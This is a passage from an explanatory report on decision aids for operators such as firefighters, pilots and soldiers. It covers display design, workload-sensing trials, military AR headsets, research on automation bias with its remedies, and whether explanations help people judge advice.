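| 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

Above 75 per cent reliability, operators take more correct actions on average with the command display, but what matters is the system's reliability in the situation at hand. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right only 60 per cent of the time in situations its designers rarely saw. Operators are also least able to catch errors in those situations, and the command display leaves them slightly worse off than having no aid.

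Some tasks still need a command display. Two airliners on a collision course have to move in opposite directions within seconds, and neither crew can work out the right choice alone. TCAS uses both kinds of display in turn. It normally points out the other aircraft first and orders a climb or descent only if the danger grows. An advisory system for the crew leader could likewise show "fire below you" while there is time to think, and switch to "out now" if time runs short.

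### One option or several

A single recommendation is quick to read, but it can narrow the operator's own search for alternatives. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy studied this in 1994 with airline pilots who had to reroute a flight around bad weather. Some used software that only let them sketch and check routes, and others used software that also proposed a route. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose it, partly because the proposal influenced which alternatives they examined.

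Showing several options helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Three routes down the same corridor share the same risk, while "search", "withdraw" and "withdraw and use the ladder" are real alternatives. The leader should probably see no more than two options, and the second should appear only if a fact the leader might know, such as a locked gate to the courtyard, would make it the better one.

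### Showing confidence

An operator who knows only that a system is right 80 per cent of the time can't tell which fifth of its advice to reject. John McGuirl and Sarter returned to icing in 2006 to test whether showing pilots the system's confidence in each case would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence for displaying confidence, provided the stated confidence falls when the system is more likely to be wrong. If a system reported 95 per cent confidence about a house with an undetected basement fire, the operator would be more likely to follow bad advice.

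A system can show its confidence without using a number. Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz (2002) had people judge whether radar contacts were hostile or friendly from symbols that were blurrier when the identification was less certain. People who saw only the blurred symbols did as well as people who also saw probabilities, and better on some measures. Blurred symbols suit a small screen because they add nothing to read.

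Any number shown should be the one the operator needs for the decision. A pilot who sees a 10 per cent chance of dangerous weather on each of four legs needs the risk for the whole flight. If the legs are independent, the chance of meeting dangerous weather at least once is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and few people can work that out while flying. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes an experiment in which university students used combined risks of this kind in weather decisions. According to the paper, the task was simple, and expert pilots with a full set of weather products might ignore an unfamiliar probability. A combined risk would also help the leader, who needs the risk of the whole trip to the bedroom and back more than the risk of the next ten seconds.

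### When the system has no good answer

A blank screen could mean that there is nothing to report, that the software can't choose between the options, or that the battery has died. The crew's leader would act differently in each case, so the display should distinguish them. It should also remove outdated advice and keep whatever is still reliable. For example, if the tracker can't determine which floor the crew is on, the system can remove its route to the stairs, show that the floor is unknown, and keep showing how much air each firefighter has left.

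Advice that vanishes and returns can do harm too. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and came back several times, even though their guidance no longer suited the state of the aircraft. French investigators thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up, which held the aircraft in its fatal stall. They asked regulators to review the logic that makes the bars reappear and to consider when the crew should have to switch them back on. An advisory system should therefore make it as noticeable when its advice resumes as when it fails.

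### Sight, sound and touch

People can't find what they need on a screen that shows every useful fact. *Augmented Visual Feedback* examines an alternative, in which the computer turns raw data into a picture suited to the task. In its experiment, novices with a diagram that marked conflicts between aircraft detected more conflicts and found the task easier than novices without it. But they also spent much of their time looking at the diagram and less on the rest of the screen, and some misread the diagram.

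A display in a person's line of sight can still draw attention away from the scene behind it. In a NASA simulator study around 1980, some experienced pilots landing with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view ahead, failed to see another aircraft on the runway, though they were looking straight at it. Attention can stay on the symbols even when the eyes also take in the scene, and a soldier's display glasses create the same conditions.

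Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but speech competes with the radio and is gone once spoken. *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) describes a raid in which the commander didn't hear over the radio that the plan had changed. Another commander had to grab him to tell him. He then radioed his own troops, and they didn't respond either.

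Touch is the least busy of these senses, but it carries little information. The same paper describes a belt with 12 pairs of vibrating units, arranged like the hours on a clock. The belt pulses on the side the wearer should turn towards. It can signal "left" without using the wearer's eyes or ears, but it can't convey that the left-hand stairs are hot and passable for another minute, so it almost has to be a command display.

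### Measuring the operator's workload

A message that suits a leader resting on the stairs may not suit the same leader in the corridor. Horvitz's threshold for interrupting depends on the operator's workload, and DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme tried to estimate workload from bodily measurements. Augmented cognition, in its original sense, means using that estimate to simplify the display, delay less urgent messages or present them through another sense.

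The programme used the word "gauge" for a sensor together with the calculation that turns its signal into an estimate. One of Honeywell's gauges, the engagement index, divides the strength of fast brain waves by the strength of slower ones:

Engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

If beta is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 0.5. If beta rises to 9 and alpha falls to 5, the index rises to 1.0, which the software treats as a sign of greater alertness. Other gauges used the time between heartbeats, the sweat on the skin, the width of the pupils or how a person leaned towards the screen. All of these change with mental effort, but also for other reasons, such as darkness, which widens the pupils, or climbing stairs, which speeds up the heart.

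In *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, St. John, Kobus and colleagues report a test of 20 gauges from 11 research groups. Participants played a simplified naval air-defence game in 15-minute scenarios, each with 12 waves of 6 to 24 aircraft. They had to watch the aircraft, warn some and fire on others according to fixed rules. The researchers varied the number of aircraft, the share that might be hostile (33 or 67 per cent) and whether participants also had to do an auditory memory task.

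Eleven gauges tracked at least one of these changes. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a gauge that measured nothing would have a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests (1 − 0.95³ = 0.14), so about three in 20 would pass by chance. Eleven is well above that, though one or two of them may have passed by chance.

The gauges did not work equally well for everyone. St. John and colleagues counted the participants for whom a gauge's average correlation with the number of aircraft was above 0.3, a low bar because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. Four brain-wave gauges met it for every participant, the pupil gauge for 57 per cent and the heartbeat gauge for none. Two gauges based on mouse clicks and mouse pressure also met it for everyone, but more aircraft require more clicks, so these two may have measured on-screen work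 more than mental state. They also require a mouse, which a soldier on patrol does not have.

None of the three gauges of bodily arousal tracked any of the changes. St. John and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the game caused little stress because they had no serious consequences, and they recommend keeping these gauges for further work. They also warn that the samples were small and that some of the brain-wave gauges needed the game to signal when each event occurred. Real tasks seldom provide such a signal.

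### Honeywell's soldier trials

In the programme's next phase, four companies connected gauges to software that changed what the operator received. Honeywell built its version for infantry. *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2005) describes its main component, a message scheduler. When workload was high, the scheduler sent low-priority messages to a tablet for later and added tones or text to urgent ones. If the brain signals suggested that the soldier hadn't taken in a message, the scheduler repeated it.

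The designers also considered when each system should turn off. The scheduler stayed on until workload had fallen and the soldier had read the deferred messages, because a soldier who had missed earlier messages might not understand the next one. The touch belt stayed on until the wearer reached safety, because switching it off halfway would leave the wearer lost in an unfamiliar street.

The software treated workload as high if any one of three gauges registered high, because workload shows up on different gauges in different people. This rule catches more overload but also produces more false alarms. If each gauge wrongly registered high 10 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the software would wrongly treat workload as high 27 per cent of the time. One of the three was Clemson University's heartbeat gauge, which had not tracked workload in any participant in the earlier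 experiment.

Honeywell ran four evaluations:

- Twelve people moved through a virtual town at a desktop computer. When they failed to acknowledge a message, the gauges called for a repeat 72 per cent of the time. When they did acknowledge it, the software still repeated it about 24 per cent of the time. Situation awareness improved under high workload.
- Fourteen people did similar tasks with more kinds of help. Message comprehension doubled with the scheduler, and the belt cut evacuation time by 20 per cent. An aid that filled in requests for medical evacuation improved the communication of critical information by 96 per cent.
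- Twelve people carried a dummy rifle in a space of 8 by 12 feet and kept running counts of soldiers in their heads. The scheduler held messages back when the gauges indicated that the person was memorising. Performance on the memory task was over 150 per cent better than with messages delayed at random.
- Six people followed radio reports and searched images for targets on a tablet. They identified 87 per cent of targets at low workload, 46 per cent at high workload, and 61 per cent at high workload when software marked possible targets. They also searched real woods for hidden "snipers", on the move, but without any help from the system.

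These results show that the help was useful, but most of them don't show that the brain sensors were. A belt that points the way to safety would help a lost soldier whether or not anyone measured brain waves. Only the third evaluation isolates the effect of timing, because both groups had messages delayed but the gauges determined the timing for only one. Even there, a simple rule might have worked as well, such as holding messages whenever the soldier's count has just changed. None of the four evaluations tested the complete system with soldiers in the field, since the six people outdoors received no help.

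*DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006), the programme's own report, credits Honeywell with a 380 per cent improvement against a target of 100 per cent, and Lockheed Martin with 642 per cent against a target of 500. Such percentages are hard to interpret, because a rise from 1 to 4.8 out of 100 and a rise from 20 to 96 are both 380 per cent improvements. Dorneich and colleagues report that the belt reduced enemy encounters by over 350 per cent, although a count cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. They presumably mean that people without the belt met several times as many enemies as people with it.

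Critics doubted that the equipment could work outside the laboratory. *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* argues that the field needed better sensing hardware and signal processing to progress significantly or reach operational use. Brain signals at the scalp are tiny, and the jaw and neck muscles produce much larger ones. Walking, sweating and a tight helmet also disturb the electrodes.

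Two decades later, the military is still studying whether a comfortable sensor can measure mental state. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the start-up Neurable and the US Air Force are investigating whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Headphones are far more practical than a cap of wires, but measuring fitness over a day or a week is easier than deciding whether to hold back a message in the next second. Some scientists told Sternstein that the ability to monitor soldiers' minds may outpace the ability to protect the data from misuse. Soldiers might reasonably worry that a record of overload will affect their next promotion, and those who do have a reason to leave the headphones off.

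### Glasses and headsets

The US Army's largest current effort, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), focuses on the display itself. It follows the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that Microsoft adapted from its HoloLens 2 under a 2018 contract worth up to $22 billion. After an operational test in 2022, the Pentagon's testing office reported that most soldiers had at least one symptom such as headache, eyestrain or nausea, and that they hit fewer targets, more slowly, with the headset than with their existing equipment.

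Anduril took over that contract in 2025 and now has two related projects. Anduril's $159 million SBMC contract is for glasses that attach to the Army's standard helmet, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Anduril is funding the other project, EagleEye, itself. EagleEye combines the helmet and glasses in one unit, which the Army hasn't requested. Both would use Anduril's Lattice software to show maps, routes and nearby drones, and to mark threats such as enemy trucks. A soldier could ask for a medical evacuation in ordinary words, and a language model (Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude) would turn the request into commands for other machines.

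Some of this hardware exists. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that Anduril has built hundreds of first-phase SBMC systems and recently tested equipment with the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment. The next version, with a horizontal field of view almost 70 per cent wider, is due for testing from early 2027. Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye's Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging* reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has published images from EagleEye's night vision and claims an 84-degree field of view. Conventional military goggles offer about 40 degrees. Images chosen by the company are weak evidence of how the system performs in dust or smoke. RBC-Ukraine reports that mass production will begin no earlier than 2028.

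Rivet, a start-up in Washington, is developing smart glasses for the same programme. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, told Terrill that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army (*Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, 2026). He also envisages a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones, but the deliveries do not demonstrate this. A third supplier, Elbit America, planned to deliver and test prototypes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

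None of these accounts includes results on how well soldiers make decisions while wearing the glasses. RBC-Ukraine reports that former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND worry that a soldier who has to listen to the radio, read graphics and watch the surroundings at once will lose concentration. The glasses also need batteries, which add to the more than 45 kilograms soldiers already carry. Smack's planned forearm screen would leave the soldier's view clear, but the soldier would have to look down to read it.

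The companies answer that software will choose what to show. That could work. A good filter might give a soldier less to take in than a radio and a paper map do. Widening the field of view doesn't test whether the filter works, because the pilots in the NASA simulator could see the whole runway. A better test would send squads through the same streets with the display on and off, and count how many soldiers fail to notice a person stepping out of a doorway.

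## When people follow wrong advice or reject right advice

Operators make an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a soldier whose glasses mark nothing in a doorway may stop looking at doorways. Operators make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as when a crew leader searches an empty bedroom because the software recommended it. Both errors are over-reliance if the operator could have caught the mistake. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A leader who has heard three false warnings about the stairs, for instance, may ignore a fourth that is correct.

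Psychologists describe two habits behind over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is watching a machine less closely than its record justifies. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice.

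### What the operator adds to the machine

Suppose the leader has two options, to search or to withdraw, and the system recommends the better one 90 per cent of the time. The leader accepts 95 per cent of right advice and catches 30 per cent of wrong advice. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one, so the share of right decisions is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

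The leader and the system together are right 88.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the system alone. To match it, the leader would have to catch 45 per cent of the errors. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so rejecting 5 per cent of the right advice costs as much as catching 45 per cent of the wrong advice gains. The better the system, the harder this becomes:

| How often the system is right | Share of errors the operator must catch to match it |
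|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible, even by catching every error |

This is not enough to justify removing the person. The calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, but an operator who catches only the deadly ones may do more good than harm, even after several needless rejections. If the system is right only 70 per cent of the time in a real fire, the same leader raises accuracy to 75.5 per cent.

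*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in nearly all of them the person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores), but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 better than the person alone where the person was.

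In one set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people using an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it said. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. That is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it.

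The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one system. The machine also often can't replace the field operator, because the law requires a person or because the machine can't see the room. In those cases the fair comparison is between a person working with the AI and a person working without it, and the AI usually helped.

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 may have asked it the wrong questions or disbelieved its answers, but the scores don't show which.

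### The simulator experiments

In the best-known experiment on both kinds of error, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares the two groups, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced events and told students which button to press. The experimenters warned the students who had the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

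The session had 100 events. The aid missed six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average number of right responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen, students with the aid followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none of them.

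Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the 1999 abstract, the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid missed. Aided students gave about 0.13 more right responses for each event the aid handled well and about 0.52 fewer for each one it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have started to do net harm once it failed on about one event in five.

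The students guessed that the aid detected about 81 per cent of events, when it detected 94 per cent. They underestimated it and still didn't check, so blind faith does not explain the errors.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough reason to do so. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one.

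Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who explained their decisions afterwards tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. An operator's honest report that they checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that, on average, more automation went with better performance while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over. The averages were 0.51 and −0.34, on a scale where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 means that it always went with worse.

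Most participants in those experiments were students using simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict what will happen in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Their objection is a good reason not to assume the same numbers would hold on a fireground, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, since the pilots with the false fire alarm showed it too.

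### Soldiers, the public and doctors

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military work. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants received no advice in about a ninth of the rounds.

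People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so switching alone is a poor measure of automation bias. Some people who switched may have been correcting a mistake, and some may have refused right advice out of stubbornness.

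Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and this time separated right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

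Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in decisions and AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain it. The public answered in 2022 and came from nine countries. They were also right only 52 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, about the same as guessing, while the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. People who can't do a task have a good reason to take advice on it. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

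The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets respond to a system's reputation, which helps them only if that reputation matches how reliable the system is.

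The reported rate at which both groups rejected right advice, about 45 per cent of trials, is probably too high. It would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. But it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping an answer that the adviser supports is not a rejection. The paper counts 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of rounds with AI advice, about 1,560 if 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them.

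Experiments with working professionals give less reason for optimism about training. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

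In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of language-model advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received correct recommendations for six written cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second, so the course did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any.

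### Why people stop checking or stop listening

Different causes can lead to the same wrong decision. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word "over-reliance" suggests that the operator is at fault, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address every cause.

The first cause is limited attention. The students with the flight simulator had to keep the joystick moving while they watched everything else. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people monitoring an automated system missed many of its failures when they had two other tasks to do, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. Taking away one of a busy operator's other tasks might free the time needed for a check, which telling the operator to be more careful does not do.

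Trust learned from experience is different because it can persist even when people have time to check. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the system is wrong 6 per cent of the time. The operator spends an average of 167 seconds checking for each error found, and nearly every check confirms the recommendation, so checking less is reasonable. It becomes dangerous when conditions change and the system's error rate rises without the operator knowing. Learned trust may also explain why, in the targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, wrong recommendations did their extra harm only with the more reliable aid.

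Time pressure makes taking the advice the easiest choice. In the aircraft experiment, people with AI advice switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Time pressure can also make people rely too little on advice. For example, an experienced leader who has already recognised the kind of fire may have no time to consider a message that conflicts with that judgement.

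False alarms mostly lead people to ignore a system. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it is true. If only one alarm in four is true and people can't tell which, someone who responds to one in four will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the system will then miss more real events, and it isn't clear that this is a good exchange. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) gave controllers an imperfect aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

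The last cause is fear of blame. Operators who follow wrong advice can blame the software, but wrongly overruling it is a personal mistake that somebody can find in the log. Suppose a dispatcher expects four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the software as for wrongly following it. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's threshold for interrupting, the dispatcher should overrule it only when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. A dispatcher who is 70 per cent sure that the advice is wrong will follow it anyway. The service could change that by judging both kinds of mistake alike, but not by improving the displays.

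Holding operators accountable in a general way may not be enough to reduce errors. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have improved their checking, or it may only be that careful pilots tend to feel more accountable.

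### More options than anyone can check

Even an attentive operator with no fear of blame can check only a limited number of options. In the Air Force's DASH-2 test, a single tool produced 6,000 options in an hour. At one minute each, one person would need 100 hours to check them all.

Checking a random sample would help a reviewer decide whether to use the tool at all. If 30 per cent of the options are faulty, a reviewer who checks 60 of them will find about 18 and can estimate the fault rate to within about 12 percentage points, but won't identify the other 1,800 or so faulty options.

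The practical answer is to check only the options that somebody might use. Checking the top three for each of DASH-2's 20 or so problems would take about an hour, but a good option ranked fortieth would never reach a person. Requiring a human to approve every action does not solve this. A reviewer with five seconds per option already has little control, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system in any meaningful way.

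### Remedies and what they cost

A measure that makes people reject wrong advice more often can still make their decisions worse overall. Suppose it raises the share of the system's errors that the leader catches from 30 to 60 per cent but lowers acceptance of right advice from 95 to 90 per cent. With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of right decisions falls from 88.5 to 87 per cent. With one that is right 70 per cent of the time, it rises from 75.5 to 81 per cent. An experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice can't show whether the share of right decisions rose or fell.

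Training people on the system's failures is the best-supported way to reduce errors of commission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced these errors but not errors of omission. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and exposed some of them to wrong diagnoses during training instead of only explaining the risk. That group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Most of the time this training takes is spent before an emergency. A two-hour session for 400 dispatchers takes 800 working hours, and after that the only delay is the extra checking it encourages.

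Adding a second person is less promising. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the aid had not announced. Both people can assume that the machine is right, or each can assume that the other is checking. A second reviewer also doubles the labour.

Exposing operators to a varying rate of errors is meant to reduce complacency. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught 82 per cent of failures when the system's reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Operators can get this exposure safely in a twenty-minute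 simulator exercise, and nobody should make a working system less reliable to keep them alert.

Some services plant errors in live work to test whether operators notice them. Airport X-ray machines, for example, insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags and then show the screener which ones were fake. If one in every 50 recommendations were a planted error and each took a minute, a dispatcher who handles 120 recommendations in a shift would spend two to three minutes on them. The danger is that somebody acts on a planted error before the system withdraws it. This is a more serious problem for dispatchers than for baggage screeners, because a bag can wait on the belt while an ambulance sent to the wrong address loses time.

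Asking people to decide before they see the advice should protect their judgement from the machine's influence, but it also makes them hold on to that judgement even when the advice is right. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Agreeing less often worsens results with a good system and improves them with a poor one.

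Stating a plan before seeing the software's advice takes longer in some jobs than in others. The crew leader has probably decided already, and saying "searching the bedroom" into the radio takes two seconds and gives the software a plan to check. In DASH-3, waiting for planners to produce their own options first would take about 19 minutes and lose nearly all the speed that the Air Force wanted.

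Forced pauses have a more predictable drawback. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did. People liked these designs less, which suggests that operators would look for ways around them. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 120 recommendations would take an hour out of the dispatcher's shift, and in the burning corridor even one such wait could be too long.

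A service can reduce this loss by imposing the pause only where the system is weak. Suppose the system is right 60 per cent of the time in a fifth of cases and 97.5 per cent of the time in the rest, for an average of 90 per cent. If a pause in the weak fifth has the effects assumed above (60 per cent of errors caught, 90 per cent of right advice accepted), the share of right decisions rises from 88.5 to 90.3 per cent, slightly better than the machine alone. The dispatcher loses 12 minutes instead of an hour. Someone has to find the weak fifth by testing, because the software may show just as much confidence there as elsewhere.

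## Whether reasons help the operator judge a recommendation

A forced pause gives the operator time to check a recommendation, but the operator also needs something to check it against. A common proposal is that the system should give its reasons, because AI is opaque. That word covers four different problems:

- Nobody can read the computation. A neural network that finds a human shape in a thermal image combines the pixels with millions of stored numbers, and no one can turn that arithmetic into a reason.
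- The sources are hidden. The leader sees a probability of 0.875 that the man is in the bedroom, but not that one of the two reports behind it came from the dispatcher's log.
- The assumptions and weights are unstated, such as the loss of 300 that the fire service assigned to the crew.
- The reason is available but takes too long to check. The leader could work through the expected-loss formula at a desk, but not in the corridor.

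Each problem needs its own remedy. An operator who could read the network's stored numbers still would not know who saw movement at the window, and would need more than that person's name to learn how the service weighs a firefighter's life.

Davidovic argues that agents built on language models make opacity worse. Even if programmers write an explicit rule for when the agent must consult a person, the model still has to interpret it. An agent that retains information from earlier missions may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. She concludes that people cannot supervise such agents in real time, and that any tool for supervising them would also rely on interpretation. Her argument is persuasive for an agent that makes thousands of small choices about sensors, but less so for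 a single recommendation based on two reports, because a person can ask about both.

### What a reason can contain

The system could support its advice to search the bedroom with any of these:

| Kind of reason | In the burning building | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Thermal image 62%, window report 38% | Whether either report is true |
| Contrast with the next-best option | Expected loss is 80.8 for searching, 87.5 for withdrawing | Options the software never considered |
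| Provenance with dates | Movement at window: dispatcher's log, 40 seconds old, observer unknown | How much the advice depends on this report |
| Condition that would reverse the advice | Withdraw if the second report is not independent | Mistakes elsewhere in the calculation |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing for a search | Whether that argument produced the advice |

Feature weights show how much each input moved the result. The thermal detection multiplied the odds that the room is occupied by 8 (0.8 / 0.1), and the window report multiplied them by 3.5 (0.7 / 0.2). On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the two contribute 62 and 38 per cent. But the display would show the same 38 per cent if the window report were only the leader's own radio message coming back through the log. The provenance line is more useful here because it reads "observer unknown",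 which the leader can ask about.

The software can find conditions that would reverse its advice by repeating its calculation with one input changed at a time. Here, removing the window report or slightly raising the probability of flashover would reverse the advice. The leader can't measure that probability, so the software should show the condition about the window report, which somebody can check by asking.

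### Experiments with explanations

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. In those studies the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often raised their scores. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, which took about 17 seconds per review, or answered law school admission questions, which took about a minute each. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

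On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

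When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. An operator who doubts a recommendation still has to work out what to do instead. Explanations written by a person did no better than computed ones, though people preferred them. Among those judging beer reviews, 53 per cent found the human-written explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for the computed ones. A survey showing that operators like a system's explanations is therefore poor evidence that the explanations work.

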